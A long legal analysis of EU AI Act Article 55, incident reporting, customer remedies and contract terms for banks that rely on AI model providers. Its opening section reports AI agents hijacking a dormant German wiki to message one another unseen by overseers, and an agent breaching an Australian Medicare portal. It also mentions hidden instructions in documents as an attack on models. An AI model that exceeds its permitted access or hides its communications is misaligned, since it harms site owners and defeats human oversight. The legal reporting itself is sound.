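If a later incident involves only an unreleased model, its provider can argue that it owes no report. This incident was tied to a model that Article 55 covers, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already OpenAI's flagship. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI held the unreleased model chiefly responsible, and points out that the Article 55 duties begin when a model is placed on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against relying on this, because the Act may also cover models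 they never release. A signatory would find the argument harder to make, because Commitment 9 applies along the entire model lifecycle.

The Hugging Face incident also had an obvious victim, unlike another OpenAI incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing and caused no demonstrated harm. As The Next Web argues, no reporting deadline clearly applies to a model that misbehaves without doing damage. The Code requires information about "near misses", events that could have become serious incidents, only as background in reports on actual incidents.

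OpenAI nevertheless filed a report about the wiki. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay. He said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures the company intends to take. Outside researchers had found the agents, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had noticed. Because the reporting deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident, it is of little use when the provider fails to detect one.

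### Whether the provider must tell its customers

Neither Article 55 nor the Code obliges a provider to tell its customers about a serious incident. Article 55(1)(c) and Commitment 9 name only the AI Office and national authorities as recipients of reports (Official Journal of the EU, 2024; Code of Practice). The closest the Code comes to including customers is in its introductory principles, where signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and downstream providers. This cooperation "may involve entering into agreements to share information", which leaves any duty to notify customers to the contract.

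The Act's documentation duty does not help much either. Providers must keep their technical documentation for downstream providers up to date, but that documentation covers what the model can and cannot do, which a theft does not change.

Under Measure 9.1 of the Code, a bank that notices something wrong can tell the provider or go directly to the AI Office. Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must also inform the system's provider. A bank's warning can therefore start the model provider's reporting deadline, but the bank gets no notice from the provider's report to the AI Office.

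Some other laws do require notice to customers, but each covers only certain breaches:

- Under the GDPR, a provider that processes personal data on the bank's behalf must tell the bank of a breach of that data without undue delay.
- Under NIS2, a cloud platform must, where appropriate, tell its customers about significant incidents that are likely to affect its service.
- Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must inform affected users of its product about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident.

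If a thief copies only the weights from a provider's own servers and the service keeps running, probably none of these applies.

Providers have some reason not to notify customers immediately. A message to thousands of customers could alert an intruder who is still inside the network, and details of the weakness could help others exploit it. But a short notice that a breach has occurred and may have exposed the customer's data reveals little. Companies' voluntary reporting is also not reassuring. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

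### When the bank's own clock starts

Suppose a provider discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 that an intruder has copied a model's weights and stored customer conversations. The conversations include a bank's loan files, with clients' names and incomes. As a signatory of the Code, the provider reports to the AI Office on Saturday, the last permitted day, and emails the bank that evening.

The bank's deadlines start on Saturday evening, when it learns of the breach. DORA contains no rule that treats a supplier's knowledge as the bank's, and the report to the AI Office makes no difference because the bank cannot see it. For personal data, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, takes the view that a controller normally becomes aware once its processor informs it. If the bank classifies the incident as major the next morning, the timetable is:

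| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 February, 09:00 | The provider discovers the breach |
| Saturday 6 February | The provider reports to the AI Office |
| Saturday, 18:00 | The bank receives the email, and its DORA and GDPR clocks start |
| Sunday, 10:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major |
| Sunday, 14:00 | The bank's first DORA notification is due |
| Tuesday 9 February, 18:00 | Its GDPR notification is due |
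| Wednesday 10 February, 14:00 | Its intermediate DORA report is due, if it sent the first at 14:00 on Sunday |

The bank gets no weekend extension for its first two DORA reports, though some smaller financial firms may wait until noon on the next working day. The provider had more than five days before its first report was due, while the bank has 20 hours from when it receives the email.

The bank has met its deadlines even though its clients' data was exposed for most of a week before it knew. The provider is in a weaker position, because its GDPR duty to tell the bank without undue delay began on Monday. The Code's five-day deadline applies to the report to the AI Office and does not extend that duty. If the provider already knew on Monday that the conversations included the bank's files, waiting until Saturday to tell the bank would be hard to defend.

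If the intruder had copied only the weights, the bank would probably have nothing to report under DORA. DORA defines an ICT-related incident by its effect on the security of a financial entity's systems and on its data or services, and the theft of a supplier's model affects none of these. The GDPR would not apply because no personal data would have been involved. The bank might still want to know about the theft, since the stolen copy could help fraudsters.

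The bank may also learn of the breach from a newspaper before the provider reports it. Before the 72 hours begin, data protection authorities allow a short investigation to establish whether personal data was affected. DORA has no such express allowance, so a careful bank would count its 24 hours from the first credible information, record when that arrived, and ask the provider the same day which of the bank's data was involved. Unless the contract requires the provider to answer within a fixed time, the bank may have to send its first notification without knowing which data was involved.

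## Whether a deploying firm can enforce Article 55 without a contract

A deploying firm generally needs a contract to enforce a model provider's security duty in court, although national tort law may allow a few uncertain claims. Firms that build their own systems can also complain to the AI Office, which doesn't require a contract.

Article 55 does not mention customers, and the AI Act gives them no right to demand compliance or damages. The GDPR, by contrast, gives anyone harmed by a breach an express claim to compensation. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the draft law contained no right to sue, which the final Act did not add, and suggested that claimants might rely on national tort law instead. Under Article 88, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the Commission has "exclusive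 powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on models, so a bank's financial supervisor cannot use the Act to order a model provider to improve its security.

Courts may still be able to hear claims based on Article 55, even though Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive" powers. Article 88 divides supervision between the Commission and national authorities, and awarding damages is not supervision. Article 85, on complaints, also preserves "other administrative or judicial remedies". Whether a customer can sue therefore depends mainly on national law.

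### Complaining to the AI Office

Article 89(2) lets downstream providers complain that a model provider has broken the Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists an adequate level of cybersecurity among the subjects they can raise. A bank that builds an assistant for its own staff probably qualifies as a downstream provider, since the Act's definition of putting a system into service covers "own use". A bank that buys a finished assistant does not qualify.

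The complainant must send a signed form that identifies the model provider, describes the facts and explains which provisions the provider has infringed. The complainant may include information it has gathered itself. Evidence is the main difficulty because customers do not see the provider's Model Report. For example, a bank that found another customer's conversations in its own account could show that the provider's access controls had failed. It would still have to explain why the same weakness put the model at risk, because Article 55 does not protect conversations in themselves.

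A firm that only uses AI systems cannot report a breach of Article 55 through the AI Office's general complaint tool. The tool is open to any person or company, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. The tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, which according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, are mainly systems made by the developer of the underlying model. A bank that uses such a developer's own chatbot can complain about the chatbot, but not about how the developer protects the model's weights.

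Such a bank has a few indirect options. It can ask the software vendor that built its assistant to complain, though the vendor may not want to antagonise a supplier it depends on. It can write to the AI Office informally, which may prompt an inquiry but gives the bank no procedural rights. Or it can take its evidence to the national authority that supervises its AI system, which for a bank's high-risk systems is normally its financial supervisor. Under Article 88(2), that authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over the model provider if this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. A supervisor examining a credit-scoring tool could show this more easily than one that had only heard a rumour of poor security.

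A separate whistleblower tool, meant for individuals rather than companies, accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider, such as its own engineers.

A complaint can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or impose a fine, but none of these measures compensates the complainant. The Commission promises downstream providers a reference number and a notice if their complaint is ineligible or outside the AI Office's remit, but Article 89(2) sets no deadline for a decision. By contrast, when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into an AI system under the Office's supervision, the 2026 Omnibus requires the Office to say within four months whether it will act.

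If the model provider has also withheld technical information it owes under Article 53, the downstream provider should say so in its complaint. The Commission can order compliance with Article 53 more directly than with Article 55, and the information may help prove the security problem.

Complaining also carries a commercial risk. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing a file, and that the accused company can see the file when it defends itself. A bank that complained would therefore be openly accusing a supplier while still relying on its model. If the AI Office then did nothing, the bank could complain of maladministration to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding. The 2021 analysis of the draft law warned that weak complaint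 rights would leave regulators under little pressure from below. Article 89(2) only partly answers that criticism, because it gives the right to complain only to downstream providers and does not oblige the Commission to investigate.

### The information a model provider must hand over

Article 53(1)(b) entitles downstream providers to technical information about a model. Annex XII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the tools needed to integrate it, the maximum size of its inputs and the origin of its training data. No item covers how the provider protects the model's weights, who can access them or whether anyone has stolen them.

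A downstream provider can ask for somewhat more than the list contains, because the list is only a minimum. The information must also help the firm understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet its own duties under the Act. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool could reasonably ask how the model performed when testers hid instructions in documents, but it would struggle to justify asking for the provider's data centre access records.

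A firm that only uses an AI system gets no information from the model provider under Annex XII. If the system is high-risk, the system's provider must supply instructions for use, including the level of cybersecurity for which it tested the system. Those instructions will not normally cover the security of the underlying model's weights.

### Article 25(4) requires a contract

Article 25(4) comes closest to giving a customer leverage over its supplier. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies a component to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of components, so model suppliers are clearly covered. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

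Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act also adds breaches of Article 25(4) to the infringements that can lead to a fine. For large companies, the maximum fine is the same as for a breach of Article 55. If a model provider refuses to sign an agreement, both it and the bank therefore take a legal risk, because the duty applies to both.

The provision applies only to high-risk systems, and for credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. It benefits a bank that provides such a system, but not one that merely uses it. The agreement has to cover what the bank needs for its own compliance, which is narrower than the model provider's duties under Article 55. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, but the sentence that allows this still refers only to tools, services, components and processes, not AI models.

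A bank could still use Article 25(4) to ask the model provider to tell it if someone steals the model. The bank can argue that news of the theft is "necessary information", because it must protect its credit-scoring tool against manipulated inputs, such as doctored payslips, and fraudsters could test these on a stolen copy. The provider may reply that the bank should defend against such inputs anyway. The bank's argument is better, because it could respond to a theft by changing the model version or checking more applications by hand.

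A bank can also unintentionally become the provider of a high-risk system, for instance by using a general-purpose assistant to score loan applicants. Article 25(2) then requires the assistant's original provider to help the bank, including by telling it about known limitations and failures. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A clause in its standard terms would probably be enough.

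### Suing under national tort law

In Germany, for example, a deploying firm would find it difficult to claim damages without a contract. The general tort rule covers harm to interests such as health and property, but not purely financial loss. A bank with only financial losses would therefore have to rely on section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which allows a claim for breach of a "protective statute", a law intended at least partly to protect people in the claimant's position.

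According to Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, breach of a law can support a damages claim only if the law aims to protect individuals against harm to a specific legal interest and the claim fits the wider system of liability. Because the AI Act is EU law, rulings of the EU's Court of Justice matter too. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court accepted private lawsuits because they make EU rules more effective in practice. In its more recent *Mercedes-Benz* decision, it looked for a "direct link" between the parties, but it is still unclear what that requires.

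The Wolters Kluwer analysis concludes that copyright holders should be able to sue over the Act's two copyright duties, in Article 53(1)(c) and (d). It does not examine Article 55, but some of its reasoning would support a bank's claim. The AI Office cannot check every provider's security closely, so private claims would make the duty more effective. The Act also does not appear to list every available remedy. The second part of the analysis points out that the Court allowed competitors to sue over breaches of the GDPR in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), even though the GDPR's remedies are much more detailed than the AI Act's. The AI Act also allows consumer organisations to bring representative actions over infringements that harm consumers, so its drafters did not mean to exclude the civil courts entirely.

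The case against a bank's claim is stronger. The recital on the training-data summary says the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, whereas recital 115 ties cybersecurity to systemic risk and does not mention customers. The Act's representative actions are for consumers, which suggests that the drafters considered private enforcement and did not extend it to businesses. A direct link between the provider and the bank is also hard to find. In *Mercedes-Benz*, the buyer could rely on the manufacturer's certificate that the car met EU rules, but a model provider describes its security to the AI Office in confidence. A person injured in an attack that used a stolen model would have a better argument than a bank, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions health and safety.

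Even if a court accepted the claim, the bank would have to prove its loss. Suppose fraudsters use a stolen model to perfect their doctored payslips, and the bank loses EUR 300,000 on bad loans. The bank must show that they used the stolen copy rather than a public model, that adequate security would have prevented the theft, and that the provider was at least negligent. The provider holds most of the evidence. A contract would help the bank establish fault, because German law presumes it once the customer has proved a breach of contract, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

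Unfair competition law offers another route, but mainly to the provider's competitors. A rival that spends heavily on security might seek an injunction against a provider that does not, on the ground that Article 55 regulates conduct in the market. Wolters Kluwer makes this argument for the copyright duties, partly because their recital refers to a "level playing field" among providers, but Recital 115 has no such wording. An injunction that stopped the provider from offering the model could also hurt the bank.

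Courts in other member states may decide differently. French law, for example, has no protective-statute test and allows compensation for purely financial loss, which removes one of the bank's main obstacles. The bank would still have to prove fault and causation.

### Product liability and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only natural persons can claim under it, so a bank cannot recover its own losses. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, and damage to data used for professional purposes.

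A bank could still be sued under the directive. If the bank develops an app that contains a purchased model, and a defect in the model destroys a client's personal data, the client might claim against both the bank and the model provider. A bank that paid the client could then seek a contribution from the provider under national law. This right would rarely help the bank after a breach of Article 55, because the theft of the model's weights does not make the bank's app defective.

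The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made some tort claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. According to *KI-Haftung*, by Kullas and Harta, the proposal covered non-contractual, fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system. It would therefore have covered damage from later use of a stolen model, but not the theft itself. The directive might have helped banks in hard cases, but it would not have given them a general right to enforce Article 55.

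### How far the usual view holds

The table shows what the AI Act gives three kinds of firm. Tort claims are left out because they depend on national law.

| Firm | Formal complaint about Article 55 | Information from the model provider | Written agreement under Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that uses a finished assistant | No | None | No |
| Bank or software vendor that builds an assistant that is not high-risk | Yes | Annex XII | No |
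| Bank that builds a credit-scoring tool | Yes | Annex XII, plus what it needs for its own compliance | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |

A bank that uses a finished assistant has almost no recourse beyond its contracts. If it instead builds its own assistant on a supplier's model, it can complain to the AI Office in Brussels, but it cannot control the process that follows or recover money through it. The rules for credit scoring strengthen the bank's position mainly by requiring the model supplier to agree terms with it.

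The right to complain also has a drawback. To use it, a bank must explain in a signed document why it is the provider of its AI system, a role that brings its own duties. If the bank has told its financial supervisor that it merely uses the system, the complaint will contradict that statement. A bank should therefore decide and record its role when it builds the system, before it has any reason to complain.

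## Writing the provider's security duty into a contract

A customer can itself enforce the Article 55 security duty if the provider promises in the contract to meet it. That duty protects the model rather than the customer, so a customer such as a bank also needs the contract to include promises about its own data and the service it receives.

### Deciding what to ask for

The right clauses depend on how the bank uses the model. If staff use it to tidy up meeting notes, the bank mainly needs confidentiality and could manage without the tool for a week. If the model summarises loan files, the bank also needs the provider to keep the service available, keep running the version the bank tested, and promptly report any theft of the model.

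The remedies should differ too. Losses from a stolen model are hard to prove, so a promise about Article 55 is most useful if it gives the bank information and the right to end the contract without charge. A leak of loan files causes costs the bank can count, such as letters to clients and investigators' fees, so the limits on liability matter more in that case.

### What three providers offer as standard

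A bank that accepts a provider's published terms gets some protection without negotiating. The table below compares the terms of three signatories of the Code. It draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), OpenAI's *Services Agreement* and *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), and Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) and *Data Processing Addendum* (2026). A data processing addendum is the part of the contract that covers personal data. The details of Mistral's main contract come from *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.

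The clause numbers for OpenAI's main agreement refer to the May 2025 version. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* indicates that this version keeps the twelve-month cap and the exclusion of indirect losses.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Main terms undated; data addendum 24 February 2025 | Main agreement May 2025; data addendum 1 January 2026 | Main terms 25 September 2026; Additional Terms 28 November 2025; data addendum 12 March 2026 |
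| Promise to obey the AI Act | General promise to obey laws on providing the service (D.1) | No general promise | Express promise to meet its duties as provider (AI Laws Responsibilities, 3.1) |
| Security of the customer's data | Listed measures for all customer data (addendum, E.1 and Schedule 2) | Separate document of security measures (5.1) | Measures for personal data, listed online (addendum, 5.1) |
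| Breach notice | Within 48 hours, personal data only (addendum, G.1) | Without undue delay, personal data only (addendum, 2.7) | Without undue delay, personal data only (addendum, 6.1) |
| Audit by the customer | Normally once in 12 months, on agreed terms (addendum, F.2) | Once a year, or a summary of audit reports where the law permits (addendum, 2.8) | On site once a year with 90 days' notice, if documents are not enough (addendum, 9.2) |
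| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; only indemnities are exempt (L.3) | Same period; gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities are exempt (14.2) | Same period (main terms) |
| Addendum for financial firms | None listed | None mentioned | None in these terms |

All three providers normally charge the customer for an audit. None of them promises to tell customers if someone steals a model's weights.

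### The promise about Article 55

A weak clause, written for illustration, might read:

> The Provider will use reasonable efforts to comply with the laws that apply to it.

A provider could fail to meet Article 55 and still keep that promise, as long as it had tried. A strong clause would be:

> The Provider will comply with Article 55(1)(d) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 for as long as the Customer uses the Model, and will ensure that its affiliates do so. The Provider will follow the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, or any standard that replaces it. It will not use the fact that Commitment 6 of the Code no longer applies as a reason to reduce the protection of the Model's weights. If the Provider breaches this clause, the Customer may end this agreement and recover prepaid fees, whether or not an authority has found an infringement.

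The reference to affiliates deals with a problem in the standard terms. Anthropic's European customers contract with Anthropic Ireland, which promises to obey the laws that apply to providing the service. If the American parent is the model's provider under the Act, the Irish company could argue that Article 55 is not among those laws. Mistral AI avoids this argument by stating that it is the provider and will meet a provider's duties. It also promises to publish which of its products it classes as models with systemic risk, so a customer can see whether Article 55 applies.

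The clause's third sentence covers the earlier case of the bank that keeps an older model. Under the last sentence, the bank does not have to wait for a Commission decision that may never come.

A provider will probably object that the Commission should judge compliance, not an arbitrator in a dispute with one customer. It may also want to stay free to publish the weights or leave the Code. As a fallback, the provider could confirm once a year that it complies and still follows the Code, and report any Commission finding against it. The bank could end the contract without charge if the confirmations stopped or the Commission found an infringement. A provider that never signed the Code could instead show the bank its gap analysis in confidence.

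### Security for the bank's own data and service

The contract should list the security measures that protect all the data the bank sends, not only personal data. Anthropic's schedule is a reasonable template. It covers all customer data and includes 256-bit encryption of stored data, multi-factor authentication, access limited by job function, and annual penetration tests by outside testers.

Providers want to update their lists of security measures without asking every customer. Contracts usually let them do so if overall security does not materially fall. OpenAI instead lets a customer terminate if an update materially weakens security, but only within five business days of the update. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to announce the update, so a customer could lose the right to terminate before noticing the change. The period should start when the provider notifies the customer.

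The bank needs a separate promise of availability because all three providers supply the service largely "as is". A commitment to 99.9% availability in a 30-day month would allow about 43 minutes of downtime. Providers may refuse to pay for the bank's losses from an outage but agree to credits against future fees. Credits are poor compensation, so the bank should also ask for a right to end the contract after repeated failures.

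Protection against hidden instructions in documents is harder to obtain, because no provider can honestly guarantee that its model will resist every doctored payslip. A provider could still agree to test for such attacks, share a summary of the results, and warn customers about serious weaknesses it finds. The bank would remain responsible for checks in its own system.

### Evidence

The bank needs evidence that the provider is keeping its promise. The most common evidence is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period, so it is more useful than a description of their design on one day. Anthropic offers Type II reports through its online compliance centre, and OpenAI will send its latest audit reports once a year on request.

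These reports may have little bearing on Article 55, because an auditor can examine the systems that handle customers' conversations without looking at the machines where researchers store an unreleased model. The bank should ask whether the audit covered every system that holds the weights of the model it uses. It should also ask for a summary of the latest penetration test, which Anthropic provides for systems that process customer data, and for the public summary of the Model Report, if there is one.

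If the provider refuses to hand over information that would help a thief, the bank can instead accept a confidential briefing or written answers signed by the head of security. Signed answers are more useful than a sales presentation because the contract can make the provider liable if the answers are false.

### Notice of a breach

A weak notice clause, again written for illustration, might read:

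> The Provider will notify the Customer without undue delay after confirming a breach of the Customer's personal data.

The word "confirming" lets the provider finish a long investigation first, and the clause doesn't cover trade secrets or stolen weights. A strong clause would be:

> The Provider will notify the Customer's security contact by telephone and email within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect unauthorised access to any Customer data or to the weights of a model the Customer uses. The first notice need only contain the facts known at the time. The Provider will answer within four hours any question about which Customer data is affected, and will update the Customer daily until the breach is contained.

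In the earlier example, a provider discovered a theft of loan files at 09:00 on Monday and told the bank on Saturday evening. The strong clause would have required notice by 09:00 on Tuesday, and Anthropic's 48-hour limit would have required it by 09:00 on Wednesday. The provider's duty to answer the bank's questions matters almost as much as the deadline, because the bank needs the answers for its own reports.

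Providers object that suspicions often prove false and that early notices can alert an intruder. If an incident involves customer data, the bank could accept notice within 48 hours of the provider becoming aware of it. If model weights are stolen, the bank could accept notice by the time the provider reports the theft to the AI Office, with a short delay if the police request one.

Mistral's own terms weaken the objection to a notice about weights. A customer that runs Mistral's products on its own machines must report any suspected access to the weights "immediately", and then take reasonable steps, at its own expense, to limit the damage to Mistral. The customer can fairly ask for a similar notice in return.

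The same document requires customers to report serious incidents to Mistral within 48 hours and forbids them from reporting those incidents to an AI authority unless AI law requires it. Read literally, this restriction could stop a bank from volunteering information to the AI Office or supporting a complaint with details of an incident. The exception also mentions only AI laws, although a bank may have to report the same event under DORA. A contract can't override that duty, but the bank should remove the restriction and add an express right to report to any public authority.

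### Changes to the model and its retirement

A bank that has spent months testing a model needs notice before the provider replaces it. The clause should fix the version, require the provider to give six to twelve months' notice before retiring it, and let the bank run the old and new versions side by side. It should also require notice if the provider moves the model to less secure machines or stops applying Commitment 6 to it.

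OpenAI promises notice only of updates that materially reduce functionality, so it could argue that it owed no notice of a new version that was more capable overall but treated loan files differently. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms*, which cover its models on partners' infrastructure, provide for at least six months' notice before a product is discontinued, but Anthropic can end the whole contract for convenience on 30 days' notice.

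Old models occupy expensive chips, and some safety fixes cannot wait six months. The bank can therefore accept urgent safety changes immediately, as long as it is told what changed and may end the contract if the changed model fails its tests. For ordinary retirements, the bank probably needs at least 90 days in which both the old and new models are available.

### Audit

An audit right lets the bank, or an auditor it appoints, check the provider's evidence directly. The published audit rights mostly cover the processing of personal data, so a bank could not use them to inspect how the provider protects its model weights.

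Anthropic limits audits to one in 12 months unless there are signs of non-compliance or a data protection authority requires another. These exceptions don't cover a demand from a financial supervisor, so the bank should add its supervisor by name, along with the access rights that DORA makes compulsory for some services. Mistral AI requires 90 days' notice for an on-site audit, and evidence of a recent breach may be gone by then. Mistral AI has to give only ten business days' notice when it audits a customer that runs its products.

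Providers have good reason to resist inspections of the machines that hold the weights, because every visitor adds to the security risk that the inspection is meant to assess. A sensible fallback is a yearly report from an independent auditor, with the bank allowed to visit only after a breach, a serious gap in the report or a supervisor's request.

### If the AI Office restricts or withdraws the model

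The bank's contract should set out what happens if the Commission restricts or recalls the model. Although the provider cannot promise to keep supplying a model against an official order, it can agree to tell the bank as soon as it knows of the order, offer a comparable model, refund unused fees and keep the bank's data available.

Mistral AI partly does this. It may withdraw a model if it reasonably finds the systemic risk unacceptable, but it gives reasonable notice unless an authority requires faster action, and it tries to supply an alternative. Its main terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, make all payments "non-refundable". Anthropic can terminate the contract immediately if the law prohibits the service, and it excludes liability for losses from a suspension.

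The bank would also like to be notified when the AI Office opens an investigation into the provider. Providers will resist, since an investigation may end without a finding and they may have to keep it confidential. The bank can settle for notice once proceedings become public or the provider accepts a binding commitment that affects the service.

### Termination and exit

The bank should be able to leave without charge after a breach of the security clauses, a regulatory ban or an unacceptable change to the model. The contract must say that leaving for any of these reasons counts as termination for cause. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum commitment is due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer terminates for cause. A customer that left because OpenAI had weakened its security measures might therefore be billed for the rest of its commitment.

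Leaving a provider takes time, so the bank also needs the service to continue at the existing price for a transition period. Anthropic returns customer data on request within 30 days of the contract's end, and personal data becomes inaccessible after 30 days under Mistral AI's addendum. Thirty days may be enough to download files, but it is hardly enough to test and approve another model. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms*, Mistral charges an hourly rate for help with switching and excludes liability for data lost during the switch.

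A provider will almost never hand over a fine-tuned version of a closed model, because that would mean giving away the weights. The bank should instead make sure it can get its training examples, instructions, test results and logs in a usable format, so that it can use them to adapt another model.

### Liability caps

All three providers cap their liability at the customer's payments over twelve months. If a bank pays EUR 500,000 a year and suffers a loss of EUR 10 million, the calculation is:

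EUR 10 million − EUR 500,000 = EUR 9.5 million

The bank bears 95% of the loss even if it proves that the provider was entirely at fault. A new customer may recover even less, because the cap depends on fees already paid. After two monthly payments, the cap would be about EUR 83,000. A simple improvement is to set the cap at twelve months' expected fees or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

Providers defend the cap on the grounds that one weakness could harm all their customers at once, so they can't spread the risk as easily as an insurer of unrelated house fires can. Suppose 1,000 banks each pay a provider EUR 500,000 a year, and one breach costs each bank EUR 10 million. Without a cap, the provider would owe EUR 10 billion after earning EUR 500 million that year. This is a reason for some limit, but not necessarily for setting it at one year's fees. A limit that low gives the provider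 little financial reason to spend more on security.

The usual compromise is a higher cap, often called a super-cap, for data breaches and security failures. With a cap of five times annual fees, the bank in the example would recover EUR 2.5 million and bear the remaining EUR 7.5 million. A cap of 20 times annual fees would cover the whole loss, but a provider is unlikely to offer that to a customer of this size.

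The bank must also check which losses it can claim. Anthropic excludes lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses before the cap applies. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifted its exclusion of indirect losses if OpenAI breached its security measures or its duty of confidentiality, but kept the overall cap. A customer could then claim lost profits, but only up to EUR 500,000 in total. Raising the cap would not help the bank recover indirect losses if the contract still excluded them.

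Listing recoverable costs by name in the contract avoids much of the argument about which losses are indirect. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* requires OpenAI's suppliers to cover the costs of a security incident, including legally required notices, call centres and credit monitoring for affected people. A bank could ask OpenAI to accept the same list.

A provider can also remove exceptions to the cap. ConductAtlas, whose summaries of changes are machine-written, reports that in August 2026 Mistral removed an exception for breaches of confidentiality. In September Mistral also ended customers' right to object to a material update of its main terms and keep the old ones for up to a year.

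### What customers can obtain

Negotiated contracts are normally confidential, so the public evidence on what customers obtain is indirect. It suggests that customers win changes more easily when the law requires them or when the customer is very large. For example, Anthropic's terms for US government customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft keep the data addendum as it stood when the order began and limit the duties of federal customers to federal law.

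Some technology suppliers have given financial firms standard addenda. DeepL's *DORA Addendum* adds the provisions that DORA requires to the translation company's ordinary contract, and Microsoft's *DORA contract mapping* shows customers where its contracts meet each requirement. But DeepL's addendum leaves liability to the main agreement, so a bank can get every clause its supervisor expects and still be bound by that agreement's ordinary cap on liability.

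The model developers appear to be less prepared. Anthropic's list of legal documents includes special terms for schools but none for financial firms. OpenAI's page for the financial sector describes access controls and exportable logs but doesn't mention DORA. The terms OpenAI added for its financial products in September 2026 were disclaimers and limitations, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*. Either company may still agree to an addendum in private.

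Large banks have some influence. Fortune's *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (2026) reports that OpenAI developed its finance product with Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore, and that institutions must speak to the company before they get access. That conversation is a good time to raise contract terms. The article shows that banks shaped the product's features but doesn't mention concessions on liability.

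Supervisors have also strengthened the banks' case. On 31 July 2026 the ESAs set out how financial firms should manage the risks from frontier AI. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA*, written by lawyers who act for technology suppliers, says the statement puts no new legal duties on those suppliers, but tells them to expect detailed questions about security, incidents and subcontractors, much like those that banks already ask cloud companies. It also advises suppliers to insist that demands be proportionate. A bank should therefore keep its strictest demands for its most important uses, because a supplier would have grounds to object if asked for full audit rights over a meeting-notes tool.

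Banks can gain some leverage through a pooled audit, in which several customers appoint one auditor and share the cost and the report. The provider also receives one visit instead of several. Providers would first need to change their published terms. Mistral AI limits an auditor's findings to information relevant to the individual customer, and OpenAI treats the results as its own confidential information. Anthropic's terms are a better start because they let the customer choose an outside auditor, but each bank may use the results only for its own compliance.

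Model clauses could help smaller firms that cannot afford long negotiations. Official wording can work well. Anthropic's contract, for example, gives the standard clauses for sending personal data outside the EU priority over its other terms. But providers accept those clauses because they need a lawful basis for the transfers. The model terms that the AI Office may publish for high-risk systems would be voluntary, so a provider could decline them.

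The bank should put whatever terms it obtains into a document that both sides sign. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave the order form priority over the online terms and generally protected signed orders from later updates. Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, so a negotiated amendment should state that later online versions do not override it. A firm too small to negotiate can still limit the sensitive data it sends to the model, keep a second supplier ready and insure part of the loss above the liability cap.

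## What a supervised financial institution must do itself

A bank still answers to its own supervisor, whatever its AI supplier has promised. The European Union's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), part of DORA, makes a financial entity that buys technology "fully responsible" for meeting its obligations at all times. If a model provider's failure stops a bank's payments, the supervisor will ask the bank what it did to prevent the disruption and limit the damage. The bank may be entitled to compensation if the provider breached its contract, but the breach does not excuse the bank from its own obligations.

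Article 5 of DORA places the final responsibility for technology risk on the institution's management body, usually its board. Board members must keep their knowledge current enough to understand and assess the risk. They should know which of the institution's services would stop without a language model, but they do not need to know how the model works internally. DORA lets smaller and simpler institutions do less, but they are just as responsible.

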